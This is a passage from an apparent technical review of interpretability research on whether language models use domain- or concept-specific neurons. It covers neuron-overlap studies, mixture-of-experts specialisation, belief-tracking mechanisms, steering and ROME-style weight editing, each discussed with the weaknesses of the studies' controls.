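Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. A model might therefore use similar neurons for tasks in the same domain only because they share a topic, even if they involve no shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. It represents the meanings of ordinary words but can't do most of the tasks. It answered both members of a pair correctly 77% of the time on language, 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. Guessing would give 25% in each domain. It scored below chance on the three kinds of reasoning because it usually gave the same answer to both members of a pair.

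In GPT-2, overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across domains, but this came mainly from the language tasks, and without them the ratio fell to 1.57. To compare models, the researchers used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between the two kinds of overlap in standard deviations. It was 0.37 in GPT-2 (0.17 without the language tasks) and at least 0.68 in each large model. The researchers describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker, but 0.37 is about half of 0.68.

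This control makes it unlikely that the datasets and scoring method would produce the four domains regardless of the model, but it is less useful for ruling out shortcuts. If a large model solves the emotion tasks by detecting cheerful words, those tasks will share neurons. GPT-2 failed to use even these cues, so the absence of shared neurons in GPT-2 doesn't show that the large models do anything more sophisticated. GPT-2 also lacks instruction tuning and is probably much worse at learning from examples in a prompt. Comparing pairs that one large model solves with similar pairs that it fails would be more informative, because the model would stay the same.

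The second control measured how similar the prompts were. The researchers compared the tasks by the words they contain (TF-IDF), by the average meaning of those words (GloVe), by the meaning of whole sentences (SBERT), and by the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens before its first layer. They clustered the tasks using each measure, then used a regression to test whether tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after accounting for similarity:

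| Measure of similarity | Agreement of its clusters with the four domains | Remaining effect of sharing a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Average word meaning | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence meaning | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen's token vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| (Neuron overlap) | 0.78 | – |

None of the measures recovers the domains as well as the neurons do, and sharing a domain always has a statistically significant effect. But the effect is only about a third as large after accounting for sentence meaning as it is after accounting for any of the other measures. Sentence meaning is the only measure that takes word order and context into account, and an even better measure might reduce the effect further.

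However, this control may remove too much. Two tasks that require reasoning about emotions will have sentences with similar meanings, so some of what the regression attributes to wording could be shared reasoning. The results therefore support a domain effect beyond wording but don't show how large it is.

### Shared formats and answers

Three further problems follow from the way the tasks are built. They are inferences from the task descriptions, not findings that anyone has published.

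Seven physical tasks and three social tasks share a prompt template that begins with two solved examples. Neurons that help the model follow the pattern of the examples could therefore rank highly in many physical tasks and make those tasks look alike.

The social tasks vary much more in format. Three use the solved examples, three offer two statements to choose between, and three ask an open question such as "How does Ali feel?" Only 9 of the 36 pairs of social tasks share a format, compared with 22 of the 36 physical pairs. This could partly explain why overlap is lower among social tasks (8.6%) than among physical ones (12.7%).

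One could test this explanation with the existing overlaps. There are 81 pairs of one physical and one social task, and in 21 of them both tasks use the solved examples. If these 21 pairs share clearly more neurons than the other 60, the template matters; otherwise, the domains are a better explanation.

The second problem is that the tasks with solved examples replace the whole scenario, as in the pair with the rubber duck and the iron chain, which can also affect comparisons between tasks. A neuron that responds to metal could help predict "sinks" in one task and "reflects" in another. The two tasks would then share a neuron for a material, even if the model works out floating and reflection separately.

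The third problem is that several social tasks may share neurons because their answers are alike. For example, a neuron that favours pleasant words over unpleasant ones could score highly when the choice is between "joy" and "sadness", "proud" and "ashamed", or "moral" and "immoral". The similarity controls compare only the prompts, so they don't account for the answers unless these also appear in the prompt as options or examples. One could check by asking which of two people is happier, with their names as the answers. This requires a similar inference but has no pleasant or unpleasant answer words.

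The study also leaves out attention heads, connections between components, and neurons at earlier tokens. The heads that carry "won" or "gives orders" to the end of the prompt may be the same in every domain, and a study of MLP neurons would miss such shared heads, which Kumon and Yanaka found for gaps. Different domains could also use the same neurons in different ways, depending on which heads supply the input. The results therefore concern only the neurons that act just before the answer, which are one part of what Han and colleagues call a modular architecture.

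### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results for language tasks are fairly similar, although their conclusions sound contradictory. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 15% between formal tasks, and Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 9.9% between language tasks. Neither study shows a large set of components that all language tasks use. The studies differ mainly in the overlap with other kinds of task, which was 11% in the first and 1% in the second.

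| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Connections between heads and MLP blocks | Hidden neurons in MLP blocks |
| Selection | Enough to recover 85% of performance | Top 0.1% |
| Components that oppose the answer | Included | Excluded |
| Part of the computation | Whole paths from input to output | MLP neurons at the last token |
| Models | Five base models, 2 to 8 billion parameters | Six instruction-tuned models, 24 to 123 billion |
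| Tasks other than language | Names, objects, years and capitals | Formal, physical and social reasoning |

The selection rule is probably an important reason. A circuit that must recover 85% of the performance has to include many components with moderate effects, and different domains tend to share these components. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 15% and 11% in the first study. The match may be partly a coincidence because the units differ, but it suggests that the cutoff alone can make the same network look more or less modular.

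The answer also depends on the unit of analysis, because a connection between two MLP blocks can serve several tasks even when each task uses different neurons inside those blocks. The first study also analyzed "neurons", but these were the dimensions of each component's output, and many hidden neurons contribute to each dimension.

Larger models may develop more specialised neurons, but the six models in the second study show no such trend. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 4.8 and 5.9 at 32 billion, 3.5 at 70 billion, 4.1 at 72 billion and 4.3 at 123 billion. Specialisation could still vary with size below 24 billion parameters.

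Han and colleagues point to the choice of tasks, since the "functional" category in the first study combines abilities that involve different brain networks. This could explain why functional tasks had little in common with one another, but not why language tasks shared about as much with functional tasks as functional tasks did with each other.

Running both selection rules on the same tasks and models would settle much of this question. For each of the 46 tasks, a researcher could find the smallest set of MLP neurons that recovers 85% of the performance. If these sets still overlap much more within domains than across them, the domains have different mechanisms at the level of neurons. If the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap falls to about 1.4, only the strongest neurons are specialised. Repeating the test with attention heads, and with an 8-billion-parameter model, would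 show how much the results depend on the type of component and the model size.

This comparison should include cross-task faithfulness, because two tasks may share a few neurons that account for most of the model's performance on both. The resampling baseline described earlier would also help, because a 9% overlap between two social tasks is hard to judge without knowing how much the neurons found from two samples of the same task's pairs overlap.

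### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

The models in both studies are dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons in a layer. Many newer models use a mixture of experts. They replace the single MLP block in a layer with smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Given this division, each expert might handle a different domain, such as medicine or mathematics.

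The evidence for such experts is mixed. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Mixtral, which uses 2 of the 8 experts in each layer for each token, as well as DeepSeek-MoE (6 of 64) and Qwen-MoE (4 of 60). They compared sentiment in television dialogue, exam questions from many subjects, and mathematics word problems. To find domain experts, they measured how often the router chose each expert for a domain and how certain the choice was. Only a minority of experts showed a strong domain preference.

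Multiplying the router's scores for the sentiment experts by a number below 1, such as 0.8, reduced DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy on sentiment from 60.8% to 55.6%, while increasing the scores raised it to 62.4%. These experts evidently contribute to the task. Showing that they are selective would also require measuring how the same change affects mathematics.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a domain expert. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) scores each expert by multiplying how often it is active on a domain by the strength of its preference for the domain's characteristic tokens over common ones. If an expert is active on 30% of the tokens in medical texts, and 70% of those tokens are specific to medicine, its score is 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.12. An expert that is active more often but is equally active on both kinds of token scores 0. The definition selects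 a fixed number of top-scoring experts, so, like a localizer, it always returns some, however weak their preference.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts specialize more narrowly, in specific operations that often occur in only one domain. According to the paper, experts in early layers mostly deal with parts of words, and those in later layers with grammar, domain knowledge and formatting. One expert in the model OLMoE handles patent and legal citations. That role is too narrow to cover law, so a researcher looking for legal knowledge would need to combine several experts.

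Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models. Their text samples covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They scored neuron $i$ by the total size of its contributions to a layer's output:

$$I_i = \lVert w_i\rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

where $a_i(t)$ is its activation at token $t$, $p(t)$ is the weight that the router gives its expert, and $w_i$ is the vector it adds to the stream. They kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer and measured the share that two sets had in common. For two samples from the same domain this was 58–74%, depending on the model. For different domains it was 15–24%, and random sets would share about 6%.

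These neurons were spread unevenly over the experts. About a third of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to that domain. Between 66% and 83% of these exclusive neurons were in experts where the domain had more than its expected share, although these made up only 13–23% of all experts. The router also tended to send a domain's tokens to these experts. Most experts still contained neurons for several domains. This can explain why some researchers find that experts tend to specialize in certain domains while others find no clear boundaries between them.

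Zhou's overlap figures are not directly comparable with the much lower ones from Han and colleagues. Zhou's same-domain figure compares two samples of the same kind of text, which is closer to repeating the search on new pairs from one task. It also divides the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, which would raise Han and colleagues' 12.9% on the dense models to 23%. Zhou's score depends on how much a neuron contributes to the layer, whether or not that contribution changes an answer, so a neuron for medical vocabulary can rank highly without helping the model answer any medical question.

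The most relevant result for the 46-task battery comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared multiple-choice and open-ended texts with the same content. Averaged over four cutoffs, two multiple-choice samples shared 67% of their top neurons, and two open-ended samples shared 61%. Samples from the same content category but in different formats shared only 35%. Format can therefore strongly affect which neurons a search selects, which makes the shared template in the physical tasks a more serious concern. One could attribute the overlap to physical or social knowledge only if it held within the same domain across several formats.

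## What has been found for single concepts

Neurons that matter in many social tasks could be processing names, feelings or relationships, so finding them doesn't locate the concepts "believes" or "boss". The studies below look for narrower kinds of knowledge, but they differ in how tightly they control their inputs and in whether they test related concepts.

### Left, right and position

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, divided spatial reasoning into three abilities and wrote multiple-choice questions for each:

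- Relations: B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, and E is right of D. Where is E relative to A? (Behind.)
- Orientation: You face north, then turn right, left, around and right. Which way are you facing? (West.)
- Coordinates: You start at (0, 0, 0), move forward by 3 units, then right by 2, and so on. Where do you end up?

They wrote the questions in English, Chinese and Arabic, with 200 test questions per ability in each language. They also trained probes to predict the true position or direction from the model's activations. The probe scores below are $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. All figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in the order English, Chinese, Arabic:

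| Ability | Accuracy (%) | Best probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49.0, 47.5, 31.0 | 0.37, 0.24, 0.26 |
| Orientation | 28.0, 28.0, 26.0 | about 0 |
| Coordinates | 62.0, 52.5, 57.5 | 0.40, 0.46, 0.42 |

On orientation, the model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and the probes couldn't recover the direction either. A model of this size may therefore fail many of the piano pairs, which also depend on someone turning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 0–4% on each of the three abilities, so far below chance that it was probably failing at the answer format. Even so, position was about as easy to recover from its activations as from Qwen's.

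An and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by changing one instruction in a coordinate question, such as "move left" to "move right", and copying activations from one version into the other. The answers shifted towards the other version's endpoint, most strongly for layers 14–18, but they don't report by how much. Swaps in the final layers had little effect. Replacing the last token's vector there would have to change the answer, so the swaps presumably left that token out.

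They also trained sparse autoencoders and removed the features that contributed most to the spatial answers. Accuracy on coordinate questions fell by 14.5%, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. Accuracy on orientation questions reportedly fell by 29%, which can't mean percentage points because accuracy was never above 28%. If it means 29% of the starting value, accuracy fell from 28% to about 20%. A drop from near chance to below chance is poor evidence that the features carry knowledge of direction.

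The important features for different abilities overlapped by only 12–18%. The overlap between languages was also low, though the paper gives no figure. An and colleagues conclude that the model handles each kind of spatial problem separately and reaches similar answers in different ways in different languages. However, they appear to have trained a separate autoencoder for each ability and language. Paulo and Belrose found that even autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features, so low overlap would be expected whether or not the model handles the problems separately. These autoencoders also had 114,688 features but were trained on 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of text, which is very little.

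The study doesn't isolate the concept "left", because the ablations covered many directions at once and the team tested no social or other non-spatial tasks. The coordinate questions also require arithmetic, and many of the model's errors on them were arithmetic errors, so some of the components that matter for "move left by 2 units" may be doing subtraction.

### Opposites and categories

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied four relations between words: synonyms (same meaning), antonyms (opposite meanings), hypernyms (more general, as "animal" is to "dog") and hyponyms (more specific, as "beagle" is to "dog"). They took 1,000 word pairs for each relation from the dictionary database WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into neutral sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad". They then tested whether a probe could distinguish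 the five groups.

These are not minimal pairs, because each group contains different words. Diera and Scherp trained and tested the probe on different words so that it could not rely on memorising which words belong to which group.

For each relation in Llama 3.1 8B, they selected the 256 sparse features, out of 32,768, that the probe weighted most heavily. They then added these features to the activations for unrelated word pairs, or removed them from pairs that had the relation:

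| Relation | Probe accuracy at the best layer | Net share of unrelated pairs that switched to the relation | Share of the relation's pairs that lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 74% | 66% | 24% |
| Antonym | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| Hypernym | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponym | 84% | 75% | 41% |

Changing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. "Switched" and "lost" describe the probe's classification, not the model's output, and Diera and Scherp say explicitly that they make no claim about the model's own predictions. They chose these features because the probe relied on them, so changing them was bound to affect the probe, which makes random features a weak control. The effects were also much weaker in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M.

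A minimal pair could provide the missing test. The model should predict "sad" after "The opposite of happy is" and "joyful" after "A synonym of happy is". If adding the antonym features to the second prompt changes the answer to "sad", the model itself uses them.

The study compares related concepts, which many others don't, and tests whether the probe can tell which word is more general. When the researchers reversed the words and switched the correct label between hypernym and hyponym, accuracy in Llama fell from 88% to 81% on the hypernym pairs and from 89% to 65% on the hyponym pairs. Accuracy on unrelated pairs stayed at 91%. The probe had therefore learned something about which word is more general, but part of its success on hyponyms depended on something else, perhaps the kinds of words in that group.

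### What a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single mechanism. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. The prompt states these rules.

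Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of such questions correctly. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct managed only 35%, too few for a reliable search. For the question about Carla and the cup, Prakash and colleagues propose that the 70B model, which has 80 layers, works as follows:

1. It marks Bob, the bottle and beer as the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second. The marks for people and containers are at their own tokens in layers 20–34.
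2. It copies the marks for each person and container to the token of the drink that goes with them, where they are present in layers 33–38.
3. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup from the question to the final token, by layer 34.
4. Attention at the final token finds the drink whose token has matching marks, and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second". This mark is at the final token in layers 34–52.
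5. Attention then finds the drink marked "second" and retrieves the word "coffee", between layers 52 and 56.

Steps 4 and 5 are called lookbacks. In each, the model has stored two copies of the same mark, one beside a piece of information and one at the token where that information will be used. An attention head compares vectors from the two places and, because they match, copies the information to that token.

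They tested each step by patching 80 pairs of stories. They think the final token holds a mark before it holds a word, and one pair shows why. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer changes from "coffee" to "tea". Copying the final token's vector from the second story into the first after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is the answer to neither question. The copied vector evidently represented "the first drink", and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story.

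A component that held only the answer could not produce "beer", so this result rules out the most common alternative explanation of a late swap. The four earlier piano inputs are based on the same idea.

The explanation also predicts when a swap should leave the answer unchanged. If the researchers exchange the marks at the tokens for the people and containers, the model copies the new marks to both the drinks and the question. The copies still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it mostly did. When the researchers held the vectors at the drink tokens fixed, only the copies at the question changed, and the model gave the other drink.

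In other stories, one character can see the other. Adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". To trace this change, Prakash and colleagues patched between stories in which Bob could and couldn't see Carla. Swapping the vectors of the sentences about who can see whom worked only in layers 10–23, and swapping the vectors of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither swap worked alone but both together did, as one would expect if the model needs matching copies in both places. The model may be retrieving the mark for Carla, but the researchers describe this as speculation.

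Most of this mechanism is not specific to belief. A model would also need steps 1 to 5 to answer "What did Carla pour into the cup?", and the study doesn't report a comparison with such a question. This may help explain why ablating "belief" units selected by localizers often lowered performance most on a test of tracking objects in boxes. The step that handles who can see whom is a better candidate for a belief-specific part, because who can see whom changes what Bob should believe even when the events stay the same. But that step may handle any sentence that links two people. One could test this by giving the model the sentence "Bob copies Carla's actions" and asking what is in Bob's container.

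The stories are also very uniform, with two people, two containers and a few templates. Prakash and colleagues also analysed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and reported preliminary evidence of a similar mechanism on BigToM, a more varied set of belief stories. They could not repeat every experiment on BigToM because changing one element of a story often makes the rest incoherent.

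### Category membership and plausibility

In 2024 Juan Diego Rodriguez, Aaron Mueller and Kanishka Misra used behavioural tests and interventions on models' representations to study how models extend a new property from a category to its members. For example, if all birds have some invented property, a model should conclude that sparrows have it. The models were most likely to extend the property when the animal both belonged to the category and resembled it. Components that respond to "is a kind of" may therefore also respond to similarity. To separate category membership from similarity, the pairs should include penguins, which are birds but not very similar to most others, and bats, which resemble birds in some ways but are not birds.

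Plausibility raises a similar problem. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Michael Lepori and colleagues found directions in activation space that separate possible, improbable, impossible and nonsensical sentences and help predict how people classify them. Since EWoK items contrast plausible with implausible combinations, a search that compares activations on whole EWoK sentences might find a general signal for implausibility instead of a concept like "left" or "boss". Testing the selected components on implausible sentences about unrelated subjects would show whether they respond to implausibility in general. This problem is less likely with the next-token version of an item, because both members of the pair are plausible up to the point where the model answers.

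### Information that may go unused

A model can also hold the relevant information and still answer incorrectly. One well-known question asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, prepared four versions of 100 such scenarios:

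- the original, with the constraint left unstated
- a version in which the constraint no longer applies
- the original plus a sentence that states the constraint
- the original plus a neutral sentence of similar length

The second version, which removes the constraint, reveals models that give the cautious answer either way. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was right on 89% of the originals but only 60% of the second versions, so its score on the originals alone would have overstated how well it handles the constraint.

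For two open models, the researchers trained probes to tell the first two versions apart from the activation at the last token. They then took the activation at that token from the version that states the constraint, and inserted it into each of the first two. The table shows the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Version changed | Before | After |
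|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | constraint applies | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| | | constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.0% | constraint applies | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| | | constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In Qwen, the swap multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 590 when the constraint applied, and did little harm when it didn't apply. This is fairly good evidence of specificity, because an activation that simply contained the answer "drive" should have pushed the model strongly towards the wrong answer in the second case. Li and colleagues mention a further control, using activations from unrelated scenarios, but report no results for it. Qwen favoured the correct answer on average before the swap, so the result doesn't show how often the swap corrected a mistake.

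In GPT-OSS, the swap had almost no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents the constraint but doesn't use it when producing its answer. Two details in their results suggest other explanations.

GPT-OSS had hardly any preference at the last token of the prompt, where it was measured. Its scores before the swap were 0.49 and 0.05, although it eventually answered 77% and 87% of these questions correctly. GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may use the constraint later.

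The probe already reached 87.5% at layer 4, almost as high as its best score of 88.0%. Working out an unstated constraint should probably take more than a few layers. The probe may instead have learned wording that often appears when the constraint is absent, even though the researchers tested it on new scenarios.

The rank correlation between the probe's reading and the model's preference between the answers was 0.13 in Qwen and 0.22 in GPT-OSS, so the link was weaker in Qwen, where the swap worked. The scenarios covered five families of constraints, and both the probe and the swaps combined them, so the results don't locate any single one.

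### The concept or the test format

A component found with one question format may be specific to that format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They asked about each fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

They first followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using 105 saved versions of the model. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first version that reliably recalls fact $f$ in format $t$, and $E(t)$ the first that recalls at least a quarter of all facts in that format. If every format draws on the same stored fact, then

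$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{some other format}),\; E(t)\big)$$

If the model can recall the capital of France in one format and can handle multiple-choice questions in general, it should also answer the multiple-choice question about France correctly. This prediction failed in 48% of the 1,031 testable cases, and in 50% for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Such failures don't prove that the model stores the fact separately for each format. It could store the fact once but fail to use it in some formats, for instance because the wrong options in one multiple-choice question are unusually plausible.

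Elhelo and colleagues therefore also looked for the components involved, in four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask that selects a few attention heads and MLP neurons. The training rewarded masks that met three conditions:

- Setting the selected components to zero removes the correct answer.
- When the prompt says "xx" instead of "France", restoring the components' original activations brings the answer back.
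- Neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

Such sets of components were found throughout. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29–89% of the starting value, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name.

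These effects held for new phrasings, so the masks were not just fitted to particular prompts. But the training searched for components that matter in only one format, and there may be many ways to disrupt one answer in a large model while leaving others alone. Finding such components therefore doesn't show that the model normally processes the formats separately. A useful control would split the phrasings of a single format into two arbitrary groups and train masks to affect only one group. If this worked as well, it would show that the method can find a separation even where there is no meaningful difference.

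The study covers facts, and concepts could behave differently. The word "left" appears in many kinds of sentence, which may lead a model to reuse the same components. But the top neurons that Zhou and colleagues found depended strongly on the format of the text, so it would be risky to assume that concepts are exempt.

Sentence completions seem a better starting point for a search than multiple-choice questions, which An and colleagues used for all their spatial tasks. When the OLMo models first recalled a fact in a format that required them to produce the answer, they usually recalled it in other formats too, but the reverse was often untrue. The components for multiple choice and similar formats were also harder to separate from those for other formats.

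### What transfer would show

To separate a concept from a format, a researcher can vary both. Suppose we search for the neurons behind "boss" twice, once with completions and once with multiple-choice questions, and do the same for "left". We then ablate three of these sets while the model answers multiple-choice questions about bosses. These invented figures show how far the logit difference might fall:

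| Neurons found with | If they belong to the concept | If they belong to the format |
|---|---|---|
| "boss", multiple choice | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "boss", completion | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| "left", multiple choice | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a study with only one format can't distinguish the two explanations. Real results will probably fall in between, and the second and third rows would show which influence is stronger.

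**Wordings.** Neurons for "boss", like a learned direction, should also work with new verbs. Diera and Scherp ran a similar test on their probes, replacing the training sentences with "A occurs with B". Average accuracy over all layers of Llama fell from 72% to 47%, although the best layer reached 92%. They conclude that the signals are mostly independent of the prompt, which is generous because they picked the best layer after seeing the results. Adding the selected features also switched fewer pairs, with the net share falling from 72% to 48%. When they gave only the two words, without a sentence, the net share was 70%.

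Components that matter both when the verb changes and when Ali and Wei swap places are better candidates for "boss" than those found with one contrast. It is harder to interpret a component that matters under only one of the two. One reason, suggested by the lookback mechanism, is that a model may use one set of components to record who did what and another to retrieve it. Swapping the names could affect the first set much more than changing the verb does.

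Translation changes nearly all the words while keeping the concept, so transfer between languages would rule out most explanations based on particular words. Comparing lists of important features is a poor test of this if each language has its own autoencoder. Patching activations between languages avoids that problem. Suppose the answer to a Chinese prompt is the Chinese word for "right", the answer to an English prompt is "left", and an experimenter copies the final token's activation from the Chinese run into the English one. The model should produce the Chinese word if the activation holds that word, or the English word "right", which is the answer to neither prompt, if it holds only the concept.

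The result will probably depend on the layer, as it did for "beer" and "tea". If no layer produces "right", the model may handle the two languages separately or combine the concept with the choice of language before the information reaches the final token. Repeating the swap at earlier tokens would help distinguish these cases.

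## Changing a concept by acting on the located components

Ivanova and colleagues suggested not only identifying the circuit behind a concept but also manipulating it. A researcher can do this by ablating components, steering, or editing the model's weights.

Ablation removes the information that some activations carry during a run. Steering changes the activations by adding a vector that represents the concept. Neither method changes the weights, so the model returns to normal as soon as the researcher stops. Editing changes the weights, so it affects every later run.

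The usual steering formula is

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha w$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $w$ is the concept's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The simplest choice of $w$ is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. With minimal pairs, it is the average of $h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{alt}}$.

Steering a model towards "left" doesn't change its knowledge of left. Suppose the logit of "left" minus that of "right" is 3 on one member of a pair and −2 on the other, and steering adds 4 to both. The differences become 7 and 2, so the model answers "left" both times and gets one wrong, but the gap between the two inputs is still 5. EWoK compares the same target across contexts, so the model's score doesn't change if steering shifts each answer's log-probability by the same amount in both contexts.

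### Rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first located facts by causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching, and then edited the weights at that location. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP block, $W_2$, as a lookup table. The key is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Space Needle", and the value is what the block writes in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

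1. Record the key $k_*$, averaged over texts in which the subject follows different random openings.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the loss preserves the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(v_* - W_2k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

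The added matrix is rank one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. The edit uses $C$, which describes which keys are common in ordinary text, to disturb those keys as little as possible. The rank-one structure leaves a recognisable trace, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

As a small example, suppose $W_2$ and $C$ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The key (1, 1) returns (1, 1), and we want it to return (3, 1). The formula changes the first row of $W_2$ from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The key (1, −1) still returns (1, −1) because it is perpendicular to the edited key. The key (1, 0) now returns (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), so its output changes by half as much as the edited key's output. An edit's side effects therefore depend on how much other keys resemble the edited one.

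Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to insert. These are results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Method | New answer beats the old one | The same on paraphrases | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
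| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. But Meng and colleagues had not investigated spatial, logical or numerical knowledge, and a concept like "left" has no subject to serve as the key. Using the word "left" itself as the key might also affect "Ali left the room". Even for facts, each edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

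### Editing plausibility judgments

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to something closer to EWoK. It used GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL with two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q, of short statements that a model has to label true or false, such as "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Furnishings make noise" (false).

Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL scored about 51–52%, and tracing showed no clear location. After fine-tuning, it scored 77% on PEP3k and 74% on 20Q, and tracing pointed to early MLP layers. On PEP3k, the peak was at layer 5 for the subject and the verb, and at layer 12 for the object. These locations may partly reflect how the model learned the labelling task, rather than where the original model stored common-sense knowledge.

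Gupta and colleagues then corrected the fine-tuned model's mistakes with a version of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. They chose which layers and which word to edit by trying several options on separate data. For PEP3k, the best edit at the object used layers 3–5, well before the peak found by tracing.

On the main test set, the best edits raised the F1 score, a measure of overall accuracy, from 76.5 to 91.9 on PEP3k and from 75.8 to 88.1 on 20Q. The best fine-tuning baseline reached only 80.9 and 77.4. These scores include the statements that the edits corrected, so they don't show whether the model learned anything more general. For that, the researchers took statements that both models had got wrong and added related ones. The results for GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, in percent, were:

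| Change to the model | Mistakes corrected | Paraphrases correct | Supporting reasons judged true | Statements that should keep their label and did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.6 | 31.1 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 39.6 | 39.9 | 55.7 | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuning for a fixed time | 99.6 | 68.7 | 62.3 | 25.9 |
| Edit at the subject | 72.1 | 47.9 | 35.9 | 72.7 |
| Edit at the verb | 87.9 | 37.4 | 31.1 | 58.2 |

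The verb edit, which had the best F1 score on PEP3k, corrected 88% of the mistakes, but the model still answered only 37% of the paraphrases correctly, compared with 34% before any change. The edit did not affect the supporting reasons, such as "Furnishings are inanimate objects" for the statement about furnishings. The model answered 71% correctly when a synonym replaced the object, but only 34% when a synonym replaced the verb. Gupta and colleagues describe the edits as giving balanced improvements, but this one evidently changed the model's response to a particular verb more than its knowledge of what is plausible.

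Edits at the object worked better on 20Q, but they still fell far short of changing a concept. They corrected 72% of the mistakes and raised the score on paraphrases from 34% to 48%. Of the statements that should keep their label, 84% did.

Locating the knowledge first may not be necessary. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgments in GPT-2 XL at the default layer of an editing toolkit, without tracing.

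### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit. They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME could change the fact by editing each of those layers.

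The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. If editing works best where the model stores the fact, the two should be positively correlated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

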